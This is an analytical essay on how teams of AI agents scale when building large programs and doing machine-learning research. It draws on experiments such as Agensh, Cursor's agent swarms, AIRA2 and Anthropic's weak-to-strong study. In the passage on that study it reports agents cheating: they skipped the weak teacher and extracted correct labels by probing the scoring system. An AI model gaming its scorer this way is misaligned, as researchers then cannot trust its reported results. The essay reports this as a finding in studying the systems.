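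The "AI-era Brooks's Law" comes from adding more people, each with agents. For a task of 5,000 decisions, the fastest team shrinks from 100 people without AI to about 18 when agents multiply each person's output by ten. Most of the drop occurs because there is less human work to share, since the fastest team would still shrink to 32 if integrating the agents' extra output took no effort. The inputs are illustrative, not measured.

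Liang applies the model to AI that improves itself and concludes that adding copies would not speed up the search for new architectures, because insights have to come one after another. Faster thinking would still help, since a system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of such thinking in a few days. The claim about copies doesn't follow from the equation, because work that grows in proportion to a task can still be divided, and Liang's own team formula divides it among n people. The claim depends on the extra assumption that insights come one after another, which needs separate evidence.

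### Is machine learning research like building large software?

Some machine learning research involves very little code. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, which trains a small chatbot and runs it in a web browser, has around 8,000 lines, or perhaps 80,000 tokens. An agent can therefore read the whole program, and a thousand agents can each experiment on a copy without interfering with each other. Small programs can also support progress. Training GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, cost about $43,000 at the time, and nanochat now reaches the same score for less than $100 because of better methods and faster chips.

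Even so, a short script can depend on large systems elsewhere. One record time for matching GPT-2, about two hours in March 2026, came from switching to a dataset from Nvidia. The switch may take only a small edit to the script, but someone had to build the dataset first.

A frontier company has to build and run such systems itself. OpenAI keeps its code in one private repository. It has used Apache Spark to prepare data, Ray to spread training over many machines, and Kubernetes to manage its clusters. Each of these is a substantial software project. The companies seldom say how much code they have, so nobody can apply COCOMO directly to their codebases.

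Researchers can often first test a new optimizer, architecture or training objective in a short script, where the size exponent hardly matters and the main limits are duplicated ideas and the time experiments take. But preparing data, running reinforcement learning, keeping thousands of chips busy and serving a model to millions of users all depend on large systems. Most ideas also depend on them in the last step, making the idea work at full scale alongside everything else. Lambert estimates that over 90 percent of the challenge in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* credits the leading companies' progress partly to technical leads who can manage this complexity.

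The limits on scaling software projects are therefore most likely to affect how fast a company can combine and deploy ideas, and less likely to affect how many it can test in small experiments. At COCOMO's nominal exponent, the effect would be mild. A queue of promising ideas that all have to go into the same large training run could slow the company more.

### Has AI repealed Brooks's law?

In the Fortune commentary *The 50-year-old law that governed every software company just broke*, Casado and Nagaraj (2026) argue that AI models improve with data and computing power instead of complicated engineering, so small teams can turn money into results without the old coordination problems. Their evidence is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, went from a few million dollars in revenue to billions in under two years. They also cite internal data in which larger AI companies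 earn nearly three times as much per employee as other software and technology companies.

Martin Casado is a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so he has a financial interest in the idea that companies can now absorb more capital. Abhishek Nagaraj is a business professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Those on the other side have interests too. McKinney, who argues that good design is still the scarce resource, wonders whether he is just trying to justify his own continued relevance.

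Even if the figures are right, they don't contradict Brooks's law. A business that buys chips instead of hiring programmers avoids the law by growing without a large team, as Brooks would have advised. Revenue per employee also depends on demand and prices. Testing whether the law applies to AI workers would require adding more of them to a single project while keeping everything else the same.

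## Experiments and case reports: AI agents building large programs

Microsoft Research ran something close to that test in September 2026. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of 1 to 1,024 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol the same job, the same instructions and six hours to work.

The teams have no manager. Each agent repeats five steps:

1. Read the goal, the current code and the other agents' notes.
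2. Claim a subtask by posting it on a shared board.
3. Write the code in a private copy of the repository.
4. Check the result by running the new code and the original program on the same inputs.
5. Merge the work into the shared version, post a summary and start again.

Agents settle overlapping claims by direct message. They also use the board to record confirmed facts and failed approaches. Each new note goes to every other agent, so total reading can grow with the square of team size. Zhan and colleagues keep this manageable by limiting most notes to 100 characters. If each of the 1,024 agents posts one note, every agent has to read about 100,000 characters. That is very roughly 25,000 tokens, or about a tenth of what an agent can take in at once.

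The job comes from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild an existing program. They can run the compiled original and read its documentation, but cannot see its source code or use the internet. Hidden tests check whether the new program behaves like the original. Zhan and colleagues picked the five programs on which leading models had scored worst: FFmpeg, the molecular simulator gromacs, the document converter pandoc, the programming language PHP and the code indexer ctags. The originals range from about 104,000 lines (pandoc) to 2.8 million (PHP).

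The mean share of tests passed rose from 19.3 percent with one agent to 20.7 percent with eight, 26.5 percent with 32 and 28.8 percent with 128. On pandoc, the only program attempted with 1,024 agents, the share rose from 33.9 percent with one agent to 50.9 percent with 128 and 55.1 percent with 1,024.

Adding agents kept helping, but the last eightfold increase on pandoc added only about four points. The schedule may be part of the reason. Zhan and colleagues launched agents gradually, so the largest team took an hour and three quarters to reach full size. They also told all agents to stop starting new features 45 minutes before the end. That left about three and a half hours in which the full thousand agents could start new features.

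### A rough speed exponent

Test scores are a poor measure of output, because agents probably get the common features working first and each further point takes more work. Comparing how long different teams take to reach the same score avoids this problem. On pandoc, the team of eight first exceeded 30 percent at the 90-minute checkpoint and the team of 128 at the 30-minute checkpoint. Sixteen times the agents were three times as fast, which gives

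exponent = ln(3) / ln(16) ≈ 0.4

This is well below the 0.66 to 0.80 for output in human teams, but within the 0.36 to 0.55 that COCOMO II implies for hurrying a human project.

The exponent of 0.4 is very uncertain because the checkpoints were half an hour apart. The team of eight could have reached 30 percent at any time between 60 and 90 minutes, and the team of 128 at any time in the first 30 minutes. The true speedup could be barely more than two, which would make the exponent about 0.25. If the small team took 90 minutes and the large one took 15, the speedup would be six and the exponent about 0.65.

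The gradual launch also makes the large team look less efficient than it was. One agent started every 30 seconds, so only about 60 of the 128 had started after half an hour, and an average of about 30 were running over that half hour. Using this average instead of the final number of agents raises the exponent to about 0.8. The large team had used about 15 agent-hours at its checkpoint and the small team about 12 at its own, so the large team wasted hardly any of its extra labor.

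That is probably too optimistic. The team of 32 passed 30 percent at the 60-minute checkpoint, which makes it half as fast as the team of 128. Yet the two teams were the same size for the first 16 minutes, and after 30 minutes they had used about 12 and 15 agent-hours respectively. That difference in labor is too small to plausibly double the speed. Luck or the spacing of the checkpoints must explain much of the gap, and Zhan and colleagues report no repeat runs that would show how much.

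The exponent also covers only the easier part of the job. A single agent eventually passed 30 percent too, and no team passed 55 percent, so the speedup on the hardest features is unknown.

Finally, running more agents can take more computing. Zhan and colleagues don't give token counts or costs, but 128 agents running for six hours can use up to 128 times as much computing as one agent running for the same time. At an exponent of 0.4, finishing three times as fast takes about 16 times as many agents for a third of the time, or about five times the agent-hours. A company in a hurry might be willing to pay for that, but it would also need enough chips.

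### Splitting a fixed budget

An earlier study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), was much less favorable to teams. It compared single agents with small teams across 260 combinations of nine models, six sets of tasks and five ways of organizing the work. On average, the teams did 0.3 percent worse.

Results varied widely around the average, depending on the task. Teams with a director did 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, where one agent can study company filings while another reads the news. Teams did 39 to 70 percent worse on planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and crafted the item in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could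 already see. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported problems in real open-source programs, every kind of team did 2 to 15 percent worse than a single agent.

Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total number of tokens as a single agent, 4,800 per task on average. They measured coordination overhead as the extra turns a team took. Dividing the average budget by the number of turns shows that few tokens were available for each turn.

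| Structure | How it works | Turns per task | Overhead | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 | 0% | 667 |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and a last step joins their answers | 11.4 | 58% | 421 |
| Decentralized | Agents debate as equals | 26.1 | 263% | 184 |
| Centralized | One agent directs and checks the others | 27.7 | 285% | 173 |
| Hybrid | One agent directs, and the others also talk to each other | 44.3 | 515% | 108 |

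They estimated that the number of turns grows roughly as team size to the power 1.72. They concluded that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning in teams of more than three or four. Their formula predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, which would leave about 31 tokens per turn, enough for one or two sentences.

The formula is less reliable than the conclusion because Kim and colleagues fitted it to the averages of the five structures, with at most four agents in each. It therefore mixes the effect of team size with that of structure. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in a team of seven.

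Their best-supported finding is that extra agents rarely help on tasks where a single agent already succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. In a later version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues call this threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

Kim and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Agensh because the two experiments hold different things fixed. Kim and colleagues fix the total number of tokens, so adding a second agent halves the tokens available to the first. Their results suggest that a company usually shouldn't divide a given amount of thinking among several agents unless the task splits naturally. Agensh gives each agent its own six hours, so adding agents increases the total amount of thinking, and more gets done by the deadline. The jobs also differ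 enormously in size, and one agent can finish a 4,800-token job in Kim and colleagues' study before a team has agreed on who does what.

Agensh is closer to the situation in a software intelligence explosion, where better algorithms would increase the total number of tokens a company can use. The company would still have to choose between running many agents and running fewer agents that think longer, and Kim and colleagues' results are relevant to that choice.

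*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, from November 2026, reports a test in which total token use could vary. Teams of 1 to 32 agents built eight kinds of web application, such as a library catalog and an online shop. Total tokens rose with team size throughout. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, so past that size the total grew faster than the number of agents. If a fixed job divided perfectly, the total would stay constant and tokens per agent would keep falling. The paper calls eight the optimum, but tokens per agent measure neither speed nor quality, and the test doesn't establish whether the extra tokens produced a better or faster result.

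In another comparison, the paper's "surgical team" completed 86 percent of the required functions, compared with 82 percent for Claude Code working as a single agent, but took 34 percent longer. These programs averaged about 700 lines, so one agent needed little help.

### Agents that cannot see each other's code

Some teams of agents do much worse than one agent, even with a larger budget. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks in 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add one feature in its own copy of the code. The agents could message each other, but neither could see the other's feature description or code. The experimenters then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25 percent of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features.

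The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages. The messages reduced merge conflicts but had no significant effect on success, because the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but not on what the code should do. In one failure, they divided the lines correctly but never discussed the parameter values their features would use. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warned that the changes would conflict if its partner added a certain section, and the partner replied that it would add the complete section.

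Larger teams did worse still. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. If each agent adds its own feature, some of that fall is expected, because more features have to work at once. If every feature worked 83 percent of the time, independently of the others, two would both work 69 percent of the time, three would all work 57 percent of the time, and four 47 percent. The actual results for three and four agents are lower, so the agents also interfered with each other more as the team grew.

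The setup is unusually harsh because Khatua and colleagues chose features that overlap and gave the agents no chance to repair anything after the merge. Agensh's agents merge constantly and can read each other's code. Diyi Yang, the senior author of *CooperBench*, concludes that social intelligence is the key bottleneck for AI collaboration. That may be true for agents that can't see each other's work, but a company can avoid much of the problem by giving its agents a shared repository and letting them run the combined program.

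### Large programs built by agents

Several companies have used agents to build or port programs of 100,000 to over a million lines. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project at Anthropic to write a compiler, which turns C source code into processor instructions. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports how agents at Cursor wrote a web browser. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how a newer version of Cursor's system rebuilt the database SQLite.

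The other two projects moved existing software to the programming language Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes porting Bun, Anthropic's software for running JavaScript programs. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent.

| Project | Agents at once | Code | Time | AI cost | Human role |
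|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 100,000 lines | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | One researcher set the goal and built the tests and the software that ran the agents |
| Web browser | Hundreds | Over 1 million lines | About a week | – | Cursor designed the system and revised its instructions between runs |
| SQLite | – | 4,645 and 9,908 lines in two runs | 4 hours to pass 73–85% of the tests, longer for 100% | $1,339 to $10,565 | Cursor designed the system and reviewed the code after each run |
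| Bun port | 64 | Over 1 million lines, from 535,496 in the original | 11 days | About $165,000 | One engineer supervised |
| GitHub rewrite | – | Over 800,000 lines | About 3.5 months | About $120,000 | One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work |

The number of agents and the length of the new code for Bun come from *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* in The Decoder.

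These times are far shorter than human teams would need. COCOMO II's nominal estimate for a 100,000-line program is 26 months, but the compiler took two weeks. Sumner thought porting Bun would take a small team of engineers a year. The minimum times in the cost records therefore don't apply to agents, at least for work of this kind.

The cost per line is also fairly constant, at about 20 cents for the compiler, at most 17 cents for Bun and at most 15 cents for GitHub. The two SQLite programs cost 23 and 29 cents a line, according to The Decoder's figures. There is no sign of a diseconomy of scale, even though the largest project is about 200 times the size of the smallest. This is only weak evidence against one, because the largest projects are ports, which are easier than new programs, and the companies used models with different prices.

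Lines of code also measure output as poorly here as they do in the cost records. With one pair of models, Cursor's old system needed 64,305 lines to pass the SQLite tests, and its new system needed 9,908.

The programs vary considerably in quality. Carlini's compiler can build the Linux kernel and passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites. But even with all optimizations on, it produces slower code than GCC, an established compiler, does with all optimizations off. Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones, and Carlini thought the project had nearly reached the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. The program was then about 100,000 lines long, the size at which McKinney's agents start to have trouble.

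Cursor's browser was first published without build instructions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) later compiled it and found that it displayed pages legibly but with obvious glitches. The Bun port has had the most demanding test, because Anthropic's Claude Code has used it since June 2026. According to Willison, Claude Code started 10 percent faster on Linux, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change.

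All five reports come from companies that sell AI models or coding tools, and companies rarely publish their failures. None measures how speed depends on the number of agents, so they can't be used to check the exponent from Agensh.

### Locks, gates and crowded files

Cursor's reports are the most useful on how large teams of agents lose time. In an early design, 20 agents of equal status claimed tasks in one shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, and agents held the lock too long or failed to release it. Lin found that the 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. Amdahl's law predicts this output if 30 to 47 percent of the work had to go through the lock. In that case, no number of agents could do more than about 3.4 times the work of one.

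Agensh's agents are also equals, but they can add notes to the board without locking it. Carlini used a separate lock for each task, so an agent that found a task taken picked another. The bottleneck at Cursor was the single file, not the agents' equality. But Lin also complained that equal agents avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. Cursor therefore introduced planners to split up the goal and workers to carry out the pieces without talking to each other.

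Further bottlenecks appeared with hundreds of workers. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes an "integrator" agent that checked and merged all the work. Cursor removed it because every worker had to wait for it. Requiring every change to be fully correct also slowed the work, because a single typo could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it and overwrote each other's repairs. Cursor got more done by tolerating a small, steady number of errors. The disk also became a bottleneck, because hundreds of agents were compiling the same large program on one machine. After the agents divided the program into self-contained packages, they worked several times as fast.

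The SQLite runs show how much such design choices matter, because Cursor gave its old and new systems the same models and the same amount of time. In the new system, agents record design decisions in shared documents, a neutral agent resolves merge conflicts, and changes to overgrown files are blocked until another agent has split them up. With Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 commits and had more than 70,000 merge conflicts in about two hours, before Cursor paused it. Agents collided 7,771 times in one file. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

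Most of that improvement came from making fewer changes. The new system made roughly 1,000 commits in its first two hours. If it kept up that pace, it had at most one conflict for every two commits, compared with about one per commit for the old system. Even so, the new runs passed 73 to 85 percent of the tests after four hours, while the old runs passed 11 to 77 percent. All four new configurations later passed every test.

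A team exponent for AI agents therefore depends partly on the tools that connect them, and Cursor improved its tools a great deal within months. The improvements may not carry over to other models, though. Cursor wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol but encountered runaway spirals that it had no time to fix. A thousand copies of the same model worked together in Agensh.

### Why a port divides more easily than a new design

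The agents in Carlini's project could easily divide the work while many separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different test. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one huge job. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so the extra 15 didn't help.

Carlini solved this by using GCC for comparison. A new test compiled most of the kernel with GCC and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, and an agent could narrow it down by giving some of them back to GCC. Now 16 agents could look for different bugs in different files. (Some faults appeared only when two particular files were combined, and these took an additional search.)

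A port has this kind of help from the start. The old program gives the right answer for any input, and its test suite breaks the job into many small pieces, each with a clear end point. The boundaries between modules are also settled, so an agent translating one file can determine what the neighboring files will provide. In Brooks's terms, earlier programmers have done most of the essential work. Sumner could add further checks with little effort, and Willison mentions trial runs and adversarial review, in which reviewers try to find faults in the new code.

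Speed also makes a port easier. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, human rewrites run late because other engineers keep adding features to the old program, and the new one needs those features too. A rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years. Bun's rewrite took 11 days, which left little time for the old program to change.

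When agents design a new program, their decisions affect each other, and there may be no way to test whether two decisions fit together until much of the code exists. The structure of the first version of Cursor's browser could not grow into a full browser, and Lin blames the original instructions. In the old system's SQLite run with Grok 4.5, the agents produced three separate packages for handling SQL because planners unknowingly duplicated each other's work. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, drew a similar distinction in his review of Carlini's compiler. Willison summarizes him as saying that rewriting and translating code are becoming natural tasks for AI, while design and stewardship are becoming more important.

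A detailed specification can replace much of what an old program provides. The agents that rebuilt SQLite had an 835-page manual but no copy of the program and no access to the tests. However, the models had probably seen the public source code of SQLite, GCC and pandoc in training. Rebuilding a famous program is therefore an easier test than designing one that nobody has written.

AI research includes both kinds of work. When agents move training code to a new chip or make it run faster, they can check that it still gives nearly the same numbers as before. A new training method has no earlier results to match, so the agents have to train a model to find out whether it is better.

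## Experiments: AI agent teams doing machine learning research

Several groups have measured how well teams of agents do research by trial and error. In each task, the experimenters set a goal, such as lowering the error of a small language model, and give the agents a program to improve. An automatic scorer rates each attempt. The agents keep trying until the time or money runs out, and only the best attempt counts.

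Each agent can work on its own copy of the program and never has to merge anything, so the main risk is that they all try the same idea.

### A hundred agents, alone or in teams

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents 12 tasks. Three tasks are directly about machine learning, and three involve speeding up kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on AI chips. The rest range from tracing groundwater pollution to writing formal proofs. Each agent was a copy of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and had 12 hours per task, except for one task with a six-hour limit.

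The researchers compared 100 agents working alone with ten teams of ten. On four tasks, they also tried a single team of 100. Team members shared a forum for posting results and code, and had no manager or assigned roles. The table shows the six tasks closest to AI research. Each task is scored on its own scale, and higher is better.

| Task | Best of 10 lone agents | One team of 10 | Best of 100 lone agents | Best of 10 teams of 10 |
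|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying nodes in a network | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Choosing which data to label | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.560 | 0.550 |
| Balancing a model's load across chips | 0.720 | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.820 |
| Kernel for an attention layer | 11.21 | 13.12 | 11.83 | 16.54 |
| Kernel for generating text | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |
| Kernel for a vision network | 5.65 | 6.74 | 6.29 | 8.33 |

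With 100 agents, the teams of ten beat lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27 percent higher on average. On two of the kernels, a single team of ten typically beat the best of 100 lone agents. Teams did worse on the text-generation kernel, where almost every attempt failed and the agents had little to share.

Wang and colleagues tried very large teams on four tasks. On all four, a team of 100 agents scored lower than a team of 64, and ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 scored below the best of 100 agents working alone.

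The likely reason is copying. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good ideas in a small team, but it can leave everyone in a large team refining the same solution.

The evidence for the drop is thin, though. There were at most two runs at each of these sizes, and if size made no difference, the score would still fall on all four tasks about one time in 16. The forum may also have caused the drop, because with 64 or 100 agents it held thousands of posts and its index listed only the unread posts and the newest 100, whereas small teams saw the whole index. In Agensh, a thousand agents kept raising the score, but they were adding different features to one program.

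Teams did worse with a manager. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with one agent that assigned the work and collected the reports. On all three tasks they tried, these teams scored lower than the same number of agents working alone, because the workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's findings only through it.

### How slowly extra attempts pay

A short calculation explains why lone agents run out of steam. Suppose the scores of separate attempts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, called the spread here. The chance that an attempt lands more than u spreads above the mean shrinks roughly as e^(−u²/2). The best of N attempts should lie near the level that only one attempt in N reaches:

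e^(−u²/2) ≈ 1/N, so u ≈ √(2 ln N)

The best score is then about μ + σ√(2 ln N). A budget of B agents in teams of k buys N = B/k attempts, which gives the formula of Wang and colleagues:

best score ≈ μ_k + σ_k × √(2 ln(B/k))

Here μ_k and σ_k are the mean and spread for a team of k. The square root is somewhat too large for realistic numbers of attempts, so the table uses exact values. For 100 attempts, the square root gives 3.03, while the exact value is 2.51.

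| Independent attempts | Expected best, in spreads above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

Doubling from 100 attempts to 200 adds 0.24 spreads. Going from 1,000 attempts to a million adds about 1.6 spreads, roughly as much as going from one attempt to ten.

On the network task, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a spread of 11.8. By this calculation, the best of 100 should score about 82, which is close to the measured 81.5. The best of 200 should score only about 84. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a spread of 8.5, so the better of just two teams, or 20 agents in total, should also score about 84. A single team of 100 is one attempt, so B/k is 1, its logarithm is zero and the second term vanishes. Adding members to a single team therefore helps only if it raises the team's average result.

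The bell curve often describes the scores poorly. It predicted the right winner on 9 of the 12 tasks, but on the attention kernel it predicted a 1 percent lead for teams when the actual lead was 40 percent. Lone agents' scores on that task bunched just below a ceiling, which the bell curve doesn't have.

Teams also had less of an advantage with a stronger model. When Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams led at every budget on only three of them. A team adds little on tasks that a single agent already does well, much as Kim and colleagues found.

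### Doubling the number of agents

The formula for teams leaves out time. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, fitted a law that includes it. AIRA2 is a research system from Meta that enters machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. A central program stores every solution so far with its score. Whenever one of up to eight agents is free, the program gives it a good solution to improve, or two to combine. Each agent has its own chip. The measure of success is AIRA2's average percentile among the entrants in 30 competitions:

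percentile = 100 × g / (g + 1)

g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

where N is the number of agents, t is the time in hours and the logarithms are to base 10. Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose a form that starts at zero and can never pass 100, then fitted the three constants.

| Agents | Predicted percentile after 24 hours | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| 2 | 64.4 | – |
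| 4 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| 8 | 73.8 | 71.8 |
| 16 | 76.9 | – |

Under the law, each doubling of agents should add less than the one before, and going from 8 agents to 16 should add about three points. The measured gain from 4 agents to 8 was smaller than the law implies: 0.6 points after 24 hours, and after 72 hours the eight agents were half a point behind the four. The standard errors are about 3.5 points, so this could be noise, but it makes the prediction for 16 agents less certain than the close overall fit suggests.

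As in Agensh, speed is a fairer measure than the score. One agent reached 56.8 in 24 hours, and eight agents had reached 59.9 after three hours. Eight agents were therefore at least eight times as fast as one, which gives a team exponent of 1 or more. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think a lone agent gets stuck improving one kind of solution, while eight agents continue to develop several kinds.

The advantage depended on agents sharing their work. In another test, eight agents started every attempt from scratch and saw none of each other's work. They reached 64.0 in 24 hours, about what the normal system's single agent reached in 72 hours, but hardly improved after that. Being three times as fast with eight times as many agents gives an exponent of about 0.53.

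Under the same law, sixteen agents should match the 24-hour result of eight in 12.4 hours, which is nearly perfect scaling. A thousand agents would need 1.9 hours, so 125 times as many agents would be only 12 times as fast, a scaling exponent of about 0.52. The thousand-agent estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. A single training run in AIRA2 can also last up to nine hours, so in some competitions the thousand agents couldn't finish even one run in 1.9 hours.

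For a fixed number of chip-hours, the law predicts the best result when 4.854N equals 2.631t, so the running time in hours should be about 1.8 times the number of agents. Ten agents should run for 18 hours and a thousand for 77 days. To finish the larger run within a week, a company would have to use more agents than is efficient.

### One small language model, two results

Two experiments used nearly the same language-model task, but their results appear to conflict. In the task, which comes from Karpathy's autoresearch project, an agent edits a script that trains a small model for five minutes on one chip. The score is the number of bits the trained model uses to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

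*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent that had $20 with four agents that split $20 and could not see each other's work. Both arrangements averaged 0.980. On three other tasks, the four agents did 10 to 21 percent better than the single agent.

"No gain" here means no gain per dollar. Each of the four agents had about a quarter of the money, so working in parallel they could have finished in roughly a quarter of the time. If the single agent needed its whole budget to reach 0.980, the team exponent would be about 1. But it may have stopped improving long before it spent the whole budget, in which case the comparison would not measure speed.

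Agents in these experiments tended to stall. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the growing history of past attempts that each agent carries into new proposals, which makes it more cautious. In teams working on a programming contest, the typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30, and the reasoning behind each proposal shrank by three quarters. On a kernel task, single agents changed nothing in 532 of 763 turns, nearly always because they had decided no further progress was possible. One declared 1,710 processor cycles the practical limit, but it later got down to 1,644, and a team got down to 1,077.

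The remedy is to periodically delete each agent's session and all earlier solutions except the best, then have fresh agents continue from there. To test whether history was the cause, Tan and colleagues continued a stalled team both with and without its history. The team improved by 1.4 percent with its history and by 9.2 percent without it, although results varied a lot between the three runs. Continuing without the history cost about 60 percent as much.

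On the language model, four agents that both communicated and forgot averaged 0.961. They had already reached 0.975 in the first of four rounds, before forgetting anything, so part of the gain came from communication.

Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, benefited more from using a team on a similar task. Three of the team's nine agents are analysts that propose experiments, and the other six run them. The agents criticize proposals on a forum before using computing time on them, keep a shared list of dead ends, and regroup around new directions when progress stops.

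Starting from the original script, the team reached a score of about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65. Gao and colleagues then started both from a version that the team had already tuned to 0.9777. The team reached 0.9730 in 93 experiments with seven accepted improvements, one of which was a recalibration of the starting version's score rather than a change to the script. The single agent made no accepted improvements in 100 experiments. It kept adjusting settings that were already near their best values and never proposed the change that gave the team its first success.

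The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because the four agents that brought no gain worked in isolation. When Gao and colleagues removed the shared record and the feedback from their own team, its best score worsened from 0.9777 to 0.9833. Similarly, in all seven comparisons in *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their experience and had specialized roles produced kernels with 1.9 to 27.5 percent lower delay than independent agents did.

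The budgets also differ. Tan and colleagues held total spending constant, while Gao and colleagues held the number of experiments constant and let the team use more tokens. Gao and colleagues' result means that a team can choose experiments better, but it doesn't show that a team costs less. Better choices could still be worth a great deal to an AI company whose experiments cost far more than deciding which ones to run.

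### Nine agents on a safety problem

Anthropic tried a team of AI agents on weak-to-strong supervision, a research problem that people had worked on for several years. In this setup, a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than the weak one, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

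Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing findings and code, then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents' work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The study has no single-agent condition, so it can't provide a team exponent, but it does compare two ways of running nine agents. In one, each agent received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools for looking inside models. In the other, all the agents started the same way and soon settled on a few similar ideas. They made much less progress, though they still ended at almost three times the human score.

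In preliminary tests, agents did much worse with more detailed assignments. Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but the ideas were heavily skewed towards a few directions, and many that sounded good failed in practice. Having one agent write a long list of ideas for the others may therefore reduce duplication less than expected.

The method that scored 0.97 also worked on other kinds of data, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was within the noise. This is a weak negative result because they tested only one idea there and scored it in a simple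 way.

The agents also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and skipped the weak teacher. Others extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. The researchers disqualified the hacks they found, but they had predicted none of them. They also let the agents submit as often as they liked, which made the test data closer to practice data.

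### A team exponent for AI research

The most direct measurement of speed comes from another language-model task. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with ten on Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best model that fits in 16 megabytes. Each trial is a ten-minute training run on eight chips. The ten agents, each with its own specialty, together completed 18.15 trials an hour, about eight times the single agent's 2.26.

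Running the ten agents' trials in parallel did not make them less effective. After 200 trials, the team had lowered the score from 1.0810 to 1.0731, and the single agent had lowered it to 1.0754. The team took about 11 hours and the single agent about 88. Ten agents thus got a better result eight times as fast, so the exponent is at least 0.9. Ten agents without specialties also did slightly better than the single agent, at 7.4 times its speed.

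| Comparison | Increase | Speedup | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA2, agents that share solutions | 1 to 8 agents | At least 8 | At least 1 |
| AIRA2, agents that share nothing | 1 to 8 agents | About 3 | About 0.5 |
| Parameter Golf, specialists with a shared record | 1 to 10 agents | At least 8 | At least 0.9 |
| AutoScientists, more chips for the same nine agents | 1 to 4 chips | 2.2 | About 0.56 |
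| AIRA2, extrapolated from the fitted law | 8 to 1,000 agents | 12 | About 0.5 |

An exponent close to 1 seems reasonable for teams of up to about ten agents that share their results, though this estimate is based on two systems and very few runs. It is higher than the 0.66 to 0.80 for human software teams, and much higher than the rough 0.4 from Agensh.

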